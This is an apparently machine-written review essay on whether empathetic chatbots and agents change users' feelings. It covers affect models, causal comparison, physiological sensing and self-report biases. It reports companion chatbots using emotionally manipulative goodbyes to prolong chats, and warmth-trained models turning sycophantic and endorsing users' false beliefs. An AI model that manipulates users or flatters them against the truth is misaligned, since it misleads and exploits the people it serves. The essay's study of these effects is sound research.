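# Can Empathetic Conversational Agents Change How Users Feel? Evidence from Self-Reports and Physiology

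## What it means for an agent to change a user's affect

An empathetic conversational agent is a program, such as a chatbot, a voice assistant or an animated character, designed to recognise a user's emotion and respond to it. The name does not imply that the program feels anything. For example, a user comes home after a bad day at work, rates her mood at 4 on a ten-point scale and tells a chatbot what happened. The chatbot replies that the day sounds exhausting and that anyone would be upset. Ten minutes later she rates her mood at 6.

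The sympathetic reply may have lifted her mood, but many other things would produce the same two ratings. Putting the day into words may have helped, regardless of the reply. The conversation may have distracted her. Bad moods also fade by themselves, and if people tend to open the chatbot when they feel at their worst, most of them will feel somewhat better ten minutes later. The chatbot may also have suggested how to answer her manager's email, and she may feel better because she has a plan. Or she may feel much the same as before but give a higher rating because she can guess which answer the researchers hope for. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but only the first involves empathy.

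In 2026, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% of those surveyed had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). However, 14 of the 16 national samples were nonprobability online samples, so the figure describes the respondents better than it describes young people in general (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate*, 2026). The effects of this use are disputed. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) lists hoped-for benefits, including better mood and less loneliness, and fears, chiefly that users will become emotionally dependent and that on-demand intimacy will displace human company.

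### Affect, emotion and mood

Psychologists do not agree on how to define these words. *How to Investigate Within-Subject Associations between Physical Activity and Momentary Affective States* repeats an older description of them as an "inherently fuzzy set". In *Wearable-Based Affect Recognition*, Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues (2019) use "affect" narrowly, following the psychologist James Russell, to mean a raw feeling that is not about anything in particular and that a person can notice without reflecting on it. In *There is no happiness in positive affect*, LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams (2024) use it more broadly for every pleasant or unpleasant state, including moods and emotions. Both definitions include how a person feels at a given moment, which is what the user in the example rates.

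An emotion is short, fairly intense and directed at something, while a mood is milder, lasts longer and seldom has a definite object. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of anger, which is hard to sustain but can leave a lasting irritable mood. The user with the bad day might be angry at her manager (an emotion), irritable all evening (a mood) and, when she gives her rating, tense and uncomfortable (her affect). A chatbot could talk her out of the anger without changing the irritability, so a rating right after the conversation is weak evidence about how she will feel the next morning.

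Researchers usually describe affect with two numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is. Arousal is how activated or calm the person is, whether the feeling is pleasant or not. Russell's circumplex model places every affective state on the plane that these two axes span, and *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* gives examples for each quadrant:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
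|---|---|---|
| **High arousal** | anger, fear, stress | excitement, joy |
| **Low arousal** | sadness, fatigue | relaxation, serenity |

"Feeling better" can involve different changes in valence and arousal. When an angry user calms down, valence rises and arousal falls. When a sad user cheers up, valence rises and arousal may rise too. When a user goes from furious to drained, arousal falls but the user feels no better. A single scale from bad to good misses these changes in arousal, while bodily signals such as sweating mostly follow arousal and can miss changes in valence.

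The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a widely used questionnaire, yields a "positive affect" score and a "negative affect" score. LaRowe and colleagues explain that the underlying model rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so that positive affect runs from excited down to sluggish and negative affect from distressed down to relaxed. Plain happiness is therefore not an example of positive affect, nor is sadness an example of negative affect. They checked 140 empirical articles from 14 prominent journals, and more than half of those based on the model showed signs of misreading the scores as amounts of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. A chatbot that soothes a distressed user should lower her negative score but may leave her positive score unchanged, even though she feels better than before. A researcher who looked only at the positive score would miss this improvement.

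### Recognising, matching and comforting

"Empathetic" also covers several behaviours. Park and Whang (2022), in *Empathy in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe an empathic episode as a series of steps in which the robot picks up a cue from the person, processes it, reaches an internal outcome and may then express it. They call the outcome "parallel" when it matches the person's emotion and "reactive" when it differs, as sympathy and concern do.

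If a student types that she has failed an exam, a program that recognises emotion classifies her message as sad but may not visibly respond. A program that mirrors emotion answers in a sad voice or tells her how disappointing that must be. A program that offers comfort might remind her that she can resit the exam and ask whether she has someone to talk to. A program can do any one of these without the others. It can offer a stock phrase of comfort without recognising the emotion, or recognise the emotion accurately for another purpose, such as deciding when to show an advertisement. These behaviours could well differ in their effects on affect. Mirroring a user's anger might keep her arousal high, whereas comfort aims to lower it.

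Designers often get these behaviours by writing instructions to a language model. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the instructions from a randomised trial of voice assistants. The "engaging" voice was told to express its feelings openly and to "reflect the user's emotions when it feels right", which is mirroring. The neutral voice was told to keep a neutral tone whatever the user's emotional state. For *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) built something closer to comfort into an exercise coach on WhatsApp. Their program looks for "empathy opportunities", such as a user's remark that he could have done better, and answers them as health professionals do.

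Park and Whang define robot empathy partly by its purpose, which is to elicit "a positive perception of humans". By this they mean that people like the robot, trust it and intend to keep using it. The definition doesn't require the robot to make people feel better, so a robot could meet it without changing anyone's affect.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

When a company or a researcher reports that an empathetic agent "works", they may mean that the agent seems empathetic, that users like it, that users feel different, or that users come to rely on it by turning to it for comfort or acting on its advice. An agent can seem kind without being liked, be liked without cheering people up, and cheer people up without their returning to it. People easily confuse these claims because each seems to follow from the one before.

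*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) measures how empathetic an agent seems entirely by what the user perceives: whether the agent appeared to understand the user's feelings, whether its response was appropriate and supportive, and four other dimensions. It treats whether anything inside the agent resonates with the user as irrelevant. Many earlier datasets relied on outside readers who labelled the empathy in other people's conversations. Such a reader can find a reply deeply empathetic without feeling better, wanting to use the agent or relying on it, and the label does not show how the person the reply was meant for received it.

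Liking a chatbot is different from feeling better after using it, and one small experiment measured both. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to imagine a computer problem and an emotional state, such as a rough day at work and a Word program that keeps crashing. Each person then talked to one of two customer-service chatbots. One adapted its tone to the emotion in the user's messages, and the other stayed stoic and kept to the problem. Users of the emotion-sensitive chatbot trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they had no detectable extra improvement in how they felt. Negative feeling on the PANAS fell in both groups, from an average of 2.49 to 1.90 on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between them. Because the emotions were partly imagined, the drop is limited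 evidence of a change in real feelings.

Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse pattern when thirteen people used three versions of their exercise coach over six weeks. The participants had trouble telling the versions apart by empathy and often rated the non-empathetic one as more engaging and useful. Even so, their intention to follow the coach's advice rose faster with the empathetic version. If that result holds in a larger sample, empathy can increase reliance on advice even when users neither notice it nor prefer the agent that shows it.

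People's behaviour can change without a change in the feelings they report. *Conscious experience and emotion* (Marchetti, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers flashed happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for participants to see them consciously. Participants shown happy faces drank more of a fruit drink and rated it as more pleasant than the others did, but the groups reported no difference in how they felt. A change in users' behaviour therefore does not prove that their reported mood has changed.

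Unpleasant feelings can also prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found experimentally that when a companion chatbot answered a user's goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message, chatting after the goodbye increased by up to 14 times. Users kept chatting out of curiosity and anger, and many of the angry ones came back only briefly, to correct the chatbot. A usage log would record all of this as engagement. Staying in a conversation for another minute doesn't amount to relying on an agent, but over four weeks of use, Kirk and colleagues also found that users' attachment grew while the agents' appeal declined, with no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social health.

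### The causal effect

To say that empathy changed the user's affect is to make a comparison with something that did not happen. Write Y for the outcome, say her mood rating after the conversation. Y(empathetic) is the rating she would give after talking to the empathetic agent, and Y(neutral) is the rating the same person would give, on the same evening, after talking to a neutral agent that did the same task without responding to emotion. The causal effect of empathy is the average of the difference over all the people in question:

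E[Y(empathetic) − Y(neutral)]

where E stands for the average. Imagine four users who all start at 4. With the empathetic agent they would end at 6, 7, 5 and 8, and with the neutral agent at 6, 5, 6 and 5. The individual differences are 0, 2, −1 and 3, so the average effect is 1 point. A researcher who gave everyone the empathetic agent and compared ratings before and after would see an average rise of 2.5 points, of which 1.5 would have happened anyway. The average also hides the third user, whom the empathetic agent left worse off than the neutral one would have.

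Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person on the same evening. Comparing people who chose an empathetic agent with people who did not does not solve this problem, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the Gallup survey, respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers as saying they cannot determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI companionship affects people's social lives, or whether other circumstances cause both.

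Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides who talks to which agent, lonely people, cheerful people and people who hate chatbots all have the same chance of being in either group. The groups are therefore alike on average before the conversation, and the difference between their mean ratings afterwards estimates the causal effect. Chance imbalances remain and shrink only as the groups grow. Li and colleagues instead had each person use every version in turn. This removes differences between people from the comparison, but using one version can affect how a person responds to the next.

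The estimate also depends on the control condition. Comparing an empathetic agent with no conversation at all can show whether chatting helps, but it can't isolate the effect of empathy, since the groups differ in everything about the conversation. A neutral agent is a better comparison, but it is hard to make one that differs only in empathy. In the ChatGPT voice trial, the neutral voice was also told to be formal, concise and distant, and the engaging one to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". Any difference between them could come from liveliness or the length of the answers as easily as from mirroring. A control may also be colder than the assistants people normally use, in which case a gap between the groups may reflect the harm done by coldness. Li and colleagues guard against this by including a middle version, an ordinary chatbot that is neither forbidden to show empathy nor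 given a special module for it. Kirk and colleagues also include the model's default behaviour among their five levels of warmth, but their main contrasts compare all the warmer-than-default versions with all the colder-than-default ones.

Studies use different scales, and a one-point gain on a five-point scale is not the same as one on a hundred-point scale. The standardised effect size d puts them on a common footing. It is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores within the groups:

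d = (mean with empathetic agent − mean with neutral agent) / pooled standard deviation

In Brun and colleagues' experiment, users rated how much they trusted the chatbot to assist them on a 5-point scale. The 14 users of the emotion-sensitive chatbot gave an average of 4.14, with a standard deviation of 0.77, and the 16 users of the stoic one gave 3.13, with a standard deviation of 1.09. Dividing the difference between the unrounded means (1.02) by the pooled standard deviation (about 0.95) gives an effect size, d, of roughly 1.07. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

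That is a large effect, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.8, or from modest to very large. The small sample matters just as much for the result on negative feeling. Comparing only the final scores of groups this size gives an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about one standard deviation, so the experiment would probably have missed a medium-sized benefit to users' feelings, if there was one.

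## How an agent detects and answers a user's emotions

An empathetic agent works in a loop. It senses cues such as the user's words, tone of voice, facial expression or bodily signals, and infers an emotion from them. It then chooses and delivers a response, senses the user's reaction and starts again. A mistake at one step carries into the next. If the agent mistakes a grim joke for cheerfulness and replies cheerfully, the user may become irritated, and the agent then has to respond to irritation it caused.

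### Sensing and inferring

Text is the easiest signal to collect, and people often state their feelings outright. But Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) note in *Empathic Prompting* that some people struggle to name their emotions, others play them down in writing, and irony and politeness mislead programs that judge emotion by word choice. Voice adds pitch, pace and loudness, and a camera adds facial expression.

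Their own system uses a commercial program to estimate valence, arousal and basic emotions from live video of the user's face. A second program averages these noisy readings over a short period, and a third turns them into descriptive terms and adds them to a language model's instructions. The model then uses these terms along with the user's typed message to write its reply. Only five people tried the system, so the trial shows that the parts work together but provides little evidence on whether users benefit.

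Facial expressions can also mislead an agent. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked to a humanoid robot. One program classified their facial expressions, while a language model judged their emotions from what they said. Participants often looked serious and concentrated even when they reported positive feelings, so a robot that mirrored their expressions would have looked solemn to people who were enjoying themselves. The judgements based on their words were more reliable.

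Bodily signals are harder to control than facial expressions, but also harder to interpret. In *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction*, Dongre, Behravan and colleagues (2024) used a smartwatch to measure skin conductance, pulse and skin temperature. Skin conductance, or how easily the skin carries a small current, rises with sweat gland activity. Their program distinguished stress from other states with 85.1% accuracy on an existing dataset. Eight students then wore the watch for a working day, and in the evening a chatbot told them how stressed they had been. Some were surprised because the prediction was the opposite of what they expected. The prediction may have been wrong, or the students may have misjudged their day. Telling people they had a stressful day could itself change how they feel, whether or not the prediction is right.

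### Two agents that read the body

In *The Empathic Companion* (2005), Helmut Prendinger and Mitsuru Ishizuka described an early system they built to both detect and answer a user's emotions. An animated character accompanied the user through a simulated job interview. The program recorded the user's skin conductance at rest and compared later readings with this baseline. It treated a reading 15–30% above the baseline as "high" arousal and anything more than 30% above it as "very high". For a user with a resting level of 4.0 microsiemens, a reading of 4.8 (20% higher) counts as high and 5.4 (35% higher) as very high. People differ in how much they sweat, so with a fixed threshold some users would seem agitated all the time.

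Skin conductance mostly follows arousal, so Prendinger and Ishizuka also measured muscle activity to estimate valence. The character then chose whether to show empathy, encourage the user, congratulate her or ignore the emotion.

Twenty years later, in *Empathetic Conversational Agents* (2025), Saffaryazdi, Gunasekaran and colleagues connected three bodily signals to a "digital human", a realistic animated woman on a screen. A cap recorded electrical activity in the brain, and sensors on one hand recorded skin conductance and pulse. Every 5 seconds the system analysed the last 20 seconds of each signal, because the software for measuring heart rate variability (variation in the time between heartbeats) needed at least that much data. This makes the agent slow to detect change. Five seconds after a user goes from laughing to upset, three quarters of the data still come from before the change.

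For each signal, a classifier trained on recordings of 16 other people in conversation gave two verdicts: arousal high (+1) or low (−1), and valence pleasant (+1) or unpleasant (−1). The system combined the three verdicts into a score:

score = a × brain + b × skin + c × pulse

A negative score meant low arousal or unpleasant valence, and any other score meant high arousal or pleasant valence. For valence, all three signals had a weight of 1. For arousal, the brain signal had a weight of 1, while skin conductance and pulse each had a weight of 2 because earlier research had found them more reliable for arousal. If the brain signal indicates high arousal (+1), skin conductance low (−1) and pulse high (+1), the score is 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, so the system classifies arousal as high.

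The extra weight makes no difference, because any two signals that agree outvote the third whether the weights are 1, 2 and 2 or all equal. The rule is therefore a majority vote.

The agent's face then mirrored the detected emotion. When valence was pleasant, the face showed strong happiness for high arousal and slight happiness for low arousal. When valence was unpleasant, it showed anger or fear for high arousal and sadness for low arousal. The agent replied aloud with prepared answers that matched the emotion the system had detected most often while the user was speaking. When that emotion was negative, the agent spoke compassionately.

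To check the recognition, Saffaryazdi and colleagues compared it with participants' own ratings after each conversation, also reduced to high or low:

| Signal | Agreement on arousal | Agreement on valence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 64.8% | 57.1% |
| Pulse | 65.4% | 58.1% |
| Skin conductance | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| All three combined | 69.1% | 57.3% |

Random guessing would match the ratings half the time. Combining the signals improved accuracy for arousal, but for valence the combination did slightly worse than pulse alone and was wrong about 43% of the time.

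Valence errors also do the most damage. If the system overestimates a contented user's arousal, the agent smiles a little too broadly, but if it misjudges a frightened user's valence, the agent responds to her fear with a look of strong happiness. Similarly, the agent may look angry or afraid when the user is delighted. If errors in arousal and valence were independent, the system would get both right only about 40% of the time (0.691 × 0.573).

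Reducing each rating to two categories causes another problem. On the five-point arousal scale, the middle rating of 3 counted as low. The published formula for valence splits the scale at the same point, though its signs are reversed, presumably by mistake. If the classifiers were trained on the intended formula, they learned to label a calm person in a neutral mood as sad, and the digital human would mirror sadness the user didn't feel.

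### Making a language model warm

The digital human chose from prepared answers, whereas a language model writes its own, usually without first assigning the user an emotion from a list. Developers who want warmer replies can give the model instructions, train it further or alter its internal activity while it runs.

Instructing a model (prompting) takes the fewest resources of any method, but its side effects vary from model to model. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) told two models to be warm in every reply. GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia questions fell from 73% to 62%. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 39% to 65% on school mathematics, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged reasoning. Its score on medical reasoning halved.

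Current models are already fairly warm without special instructions. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. They were often sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, but seven of the eight failed to validate users' feelings appropriately in at most 5.5% of cases. Telling the models to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic, but made seven of the eight more likely to fail at validating feelings. A researcher who creates a control agent by telling a model to be neutral and factual may therefore get an unusually cold one.

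Steering changes the model's internal activity directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) describes how to find a supportive "direction" among them. The researchers ran a model on supportive sentences, such as "That sounds really tough", and on dismissive ones, such as "Okay, that event occurred". They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

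v = μ(supportive) − μ(dismissive)

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes pushes its replies towards the supportive examples, and a larger multiple pushes them further. The researchers tried multiples from 0.5 to 4, checking each for positive sentiment and fluency. Kirk and colleagues used steering to produce the graded levels of warmth in their trial.

Steering a model towards empathy is imprecise, however. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering along directions associated with empathy shifted automated empathy scores at best partially. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) concludes that empathy has several directions inside a model, so two agents steered towards "empathy" using different examples may behave differently.

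### What warmth training costs

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples, to test whether a warmer model is also less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make all 3,667 replies warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. Two passes through the data made the models markedly warmer, and human raters also judged their replies warmer.

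The original and warm versions then answered the same questions. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, and the average relative increase was about 60%. The article's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

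Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal remark to each question. Without a remark, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when the user showed deference to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were also more likely to accept a false belief that the user stated, with an error rate 11 points higher than the originals'. In the article's example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects him, while the warm one sympathises and tells him he is right.

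To test whether any further training would have raised error rates, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training process alone did not explain the warm models' higher error rates. Reply length did not explain them either, since adjusting for it left a gap of 6.99 points. The warm models still refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their scores on tests of general knowledge, so a developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed the problem. Instructing the models to be warm, without further training, also reduced accuracy, but the losses were smaller and less consistent.

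Shi and colleagues dispute that warmth is the root cause. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, using one version of the data with the original replies and another in which every reply was warm. Training on the original replies did about as much harm as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Llama's mathematics score, for example, fell from 0.39 to 0.25 after training on the original replies but was 0.41 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute the harm to the mismatch between the rambling chats used for training and the short test questions.

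This objection is strong for small models, which seem to lose more from any fine-tuning. It is weaker for the three larger ones that Ibrahim and colleagues trained in a cold style without comparable losses. Another of Shi and colleagues' experiments also counts against warmth. Training data that resembled the test tasks removed most of the general damage, but warmth in every reply still lowered the scores of all three models on a test of whether they stand by their beliefs under pressure (Llama's fell from 0.50 to 0.27). Models trained to vary their tone with the task did better on this test, although their training included firm replies to mistaken users, which may account for some of the difference. Fine-tuning can do harm regardless of tone, but uniform warmth appears to do additional harm.

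None of these tests measured anyone's feelings, but they show that a warm agent and a neutral one may differ in what they tell the user as well as in how they say it. If a user feels better after talking to the warm agent, it may be because the agent agreed with them.

### From reply to feeling

Researchers have proposed several ways a conversation could change how a user feels. One is emotional contagion, in which a feeling spreads from one party to the other, as when a cheerful voice lifts a listener's mood. The agent does not need to understand the user's situation for this to happen, but the effect depends on the agent's tone, and a gloomy tone should spread just as easily as a cheerful one.

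Feeling understood could help by making users feel less alone with a problem. Brun and colleagues' participants rated the emotion-sensitive chatbot as more supportive and understanding, but their mood showed no detectable extra improvement. The same words may also help less when they come from a machine. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which people felt less understood once they knew they were talking to an AI.

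Putting feelings into words may bring relief no matter who is listening. The review *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which young adults either vented to a chatbot or wrote in a journal. Venting to the chatbot reduced negative feelings more than journaling did when people were at medium to high arousal. Since both groups expressed their feelings, the chatbot must have added something, but the review does not establish whether such gains come from validation, advice on coping or something else.

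Reappraisal means interpreting a situation differently to change its emotional impact. A student who failed an exam might come to see the failure as a sign that she revised the wrong chapters rather than proof that she is stupid. In *A Robot-Led Intervention for Emotion Regulation* (2025), a robot led university students and staff through regular reappraisal exercises, and their mood improved after each session. Their faces and voices were most expressive when the robot asked them to reinterpret a bad experience. This is consistent with reappraisal having contributed to the improvement, though the robot's company could also have helped. Reappraisal often requires the agent to question what the user believes, but a model that warmth training has made more sycophantic may instead agree with the student that she is stupid.

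*VIBE-Bench* (2026) describes distraction as a way to ease immediate distress by shifting the user's focus or giving them a simple mental task. A quiz could distract the user as effectively as a sympathetic chatbot, and the distress may return when the quiz ends.

A neutral agent can also provide some of these benefits by asking what happened or simply distracting the user, so it might improve how users feel almost as much as an empathetic agent does.

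### When mirroring could deepen a bad mood

When an agent mirrors a user's sadness, she may feel understood, but contagion may also keep her sad. Which effect is stronger could depend on how closely the agent matches her mood. In an invented example, a user's mood is −4 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and each reply moves it a fifth of the way towards the agent's tone. If the agent matches her exactly, contagion changes nothing. If it overshoots by half and answers at −6, her mood falls to −4.4, and a second reply that overshoots in the same proportion lowers it to −4.84. If it instead answers at half strength, at −2, her mood rises to −3.6. In this example, contagion alone deepens a bad mood only when the agent exaggerates it. An agent with a few fixed expressions can easily do that, for example by answering mild disappointment with a face of full sadness.

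Language models echo users' emotions. Chu and colleagues collected over 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit, and used a program to score the emotions in each message. For all eight emotions, the stronger the emotion was in the user's message, the stronger it tended to be in the reply. The link was strongest for joy, where the chatbot's score rose by 0.33 for each one-point rise in the user's, compared with 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than users did and less anger and disgust, but slightly more sadness.

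Chu and colleagues found that after a burst of anger from the user, the chatbot expressed more anger than usual. They conclude that chatbots amplify users' emotions, but their analysis doesn't show that the chatbot expressed more anger than the user. Some of the increase must come from the shared subject, since a user and a chatbot acting out a fight will both use angry words. People also tend to post their most striking exchanges, so the screenshots don't represent ordinary conversations well.

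In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) also found that a chatbot's tone followed the user's. In a controlled experiment, they assigned 334 people to talk with a chatbot about topics such as gratitude, guilt and depression, and had a language model score the tone of the messages from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases. On their fitted line, a user who wrote at 2 would receive replies at about 5, while a user who wrote at 8 would receive replies at about 8.6, so the chatbot raised its tone most for users who wrote most negatively.

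On negative topics, users' messages also became more positive as the conversation went on. Heffner and colleagues interpret this as users gradually adopting the chatbot's tone, which would be a helpful form of contagion. But on positive topics, users' messages became slightly less positive, even though the chatbot's messages usually remained more positive than theirs. Both trends could have arisen because the opening question asked for something emotional and the conversation then moved to more ordinary matters. To separate this drift from contagion, a study would have to vary the chatbot's tone while keeping the topic and the questions the same.

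## What self-reports of feeling can and cannot show

Heffner and colleagues scored the tone of users' messages, but a person can type cheerfully while feeling miserable. Bodily signals such as sweating also reveal little about whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. Only the person who had an experience has direct access to how pleasant it was, so researchers have to ask that person.

Because a rating is an answer to a question, it can change while the feeling stays the same. Most causes of this have a remedy, though some remedies work much better than others.

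### Four common scales

| Scale | Sample item | Scoring | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM) | Mark the figure that matches how you feel, from smiling to frowning | One number each for pleasure, arousal and dominance, often from 1 to 9 | This moment |
| PANAS | To what extent do you feel "nervous"? | Ten positive and ten negative words, each rated 1 to 5 | Depends on the instructions |
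| Mood slider | How do you feel right now? | 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good) | This moment |
| Short UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often do you feel left out? | Three questions, each scored from 1 (hardly ever) to 3 (often), for a total of 3 to 9 | A longer state |

The SAM uses drawings instead of words. One row of figures runs from happy to unhappy (valence), another from wide awake to sleepy (arousal), and a third from small to large to show how much in control the person feels (dominance). In *Measuring emotion* (1994), Bradley and Lang compared these three ratings with an older questionnaire that required 18. The SAM is nearly as quick as a slider and also separates valence from arousal, so it can distinguish a user who has calmed down from one who has cheered up.

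Watson, Clark and Tellegen (1988), in *Development and Validation of Brief Measures of Positive and Negative Affect*, introduced the PANAS because they considered many existing mood scales unreliable or poorly validated. The same twenty words can measure a passing state or a lasting tendency, depending on the instructions. A guide from UC San Diego lists seven periods, from "right now" to how a person feels on average, so a study that reports PANAS scores without naming the period omits essential information. The UC San Diego guide averages the ten ratings on each scale, while Brandeis University's version adds them up, so an average of 2.5 in one is equivalent to a total of 25 in the other. Totals range from 10 to 50, so a user who arrives fairly calm has little room to improve on the negative scale, however good the agent is.

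The loneliness questions ask how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out or feels isolated. A ten-minute conversation can't change how often someone felt left out over the past few months, so if their score falls right afterwards, they are probably judging the same months more kindly. The scale is better suited to studies that last weeks.

### Feelings now and feelings remembered

In 2002, the psychologists Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed that people answer questions about present and past feelings in different ways. Someone rating her current mood can consult the feeling itself. A feeling from last Tuesday is gone, so she has to reconstruct it from details she remembers, such as an argument or a good lunch. When asked about longer periods, she cannot recall enough details, so she relies more on general beliefs, such as "holidays are fun" or "I am an anxious person."

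Beliefs about chatbots can also bias self-reports. Suppose a user talks to an empathetic agent every evening for a month and then rates how she felt over the month. If she believes that talking things through helps, her rating may reflect that belief more than how she felt on those evenings. Asking her each evening and averaging the answers largely removes the problem of memory, but it requires many more questions, and people may skip them when they feel worst.

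Remembered feelings are worth measuring because a user relies on memory when deciding whether to return to an agent. But if she remembers a month as better than her nightly ratings show, the agent may have improved only her later opinion of it.

### Wanting to help the researcher

Participants usually want a study to succeed. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes asking some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They typically asked why, while others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked where. In another trial, Orne's team gave people about 2,000 sheets of paper, each requiring 224 additions, took away their watches and said that someone would return eventually. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they show how far people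 will go along with an experiment.

Orne argued that participants try to work out a study's purpose and then, often without realising it, behave in ways that support it. He called the cues they use demand characteristics. Measuring something twice is one such cue. A student who rates her mood, talks to a sympathetic chatbot and rates her mood again can easily guess that the researchers expect an improvement.

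In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants information about the hypothesis. On average, this shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.31. On a 100-point mood slider with a standard deviation of 20, that is about 4 points. The results varied widely. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.46 to 0.89, or from a 9-point shift against the hypothesis to an 18-point shift towards it. A shift against the hypothesis fits Orne's suggestion that people who see too clearly what a researcher wants may overcorrect to be honest. Demand characteristics can therefore hide a real benefit as well as create a false one.

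Some research suggests that the problem is smaller. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) describes tests with 2,254 people who divided money, judged a moral dilemma or reported attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about but not how they responded. Participants did not rate their mood, though, and mood ratings may be easier to sway. In *Demand characteristics moderate, but do not fully account for, the effects of facial feedback on emotional experience*, students in the United States and Kenya posed happy, angry or neutral faces and reported their emotions. The researchers told some students that the poses would affect their emotions, told others that the poses would not, and gave the rest no hypothesis. What students were told changed the size of the effect, but the poses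 still influenced reported emotion among those told to expect no effect. A rating can thus reflect both demand and a real effect.

Random assignment helps only if both groups feel the same pressure to report an improvement. Users of a warm agent and users of a neutral one may both guess that their mood should improve, and the effect of that guess cancels out when researchers compare the groups. But a warm agent that keeps asking about feelings also reveals the study's purpose, while users of a curt agent may suspect that they are in the control group. Researchers can make the comparison harder to guess by giving each person only one agent and describing the study to everyone in the same general terms. Li and colleagues' participants used all three versions of the exercise coach, which made the comparison easier to guess.

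Researchers often ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about and exclude those who guessed correctly, but this is a weak safeguard. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, cite an experiment in which the researchers told participants the hypothesis at the start, and none admitted knowing it at the end. Orne explained such silence as a "pact of ignorance" in which participants don't want to spoil their data and researchers don't want to lose it.

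Researchers can also check for demand effects by describing the experiment to people who don't take part and asking them to predict the ratings. If they cannot predict the difference between the agents, demand is an unlikely explanation. If they can, demand remains possible, but they may have predicted a real effect.

Researchers can also create demand on purpose. They tell one group that the agent should improve their mood and another that the agent should worsen it, then measure how much the ratings shift. If the benefit of empathy remains under both instructions, demand of that strength cannot explain it. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review of methods from experimental economics, concludes that good design is normally enough and that such bounding methods work well when doubts remain. Another option is to add a measure that participants find harder to adjust. Nishimura,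 Kimata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Positive Emotion Amplification by Representing Excitement Scene with TV Chat Agents*, recording facial muscle activity and skin conductance alongside ratings.

### Politeness towards the computer that asks

People tend to rate someone more kindly when that person asks for the rating than when a third party does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty participants worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more favourable and more uniform ratings. A second experiment with 30 people and a talking computer produced the same pattern.

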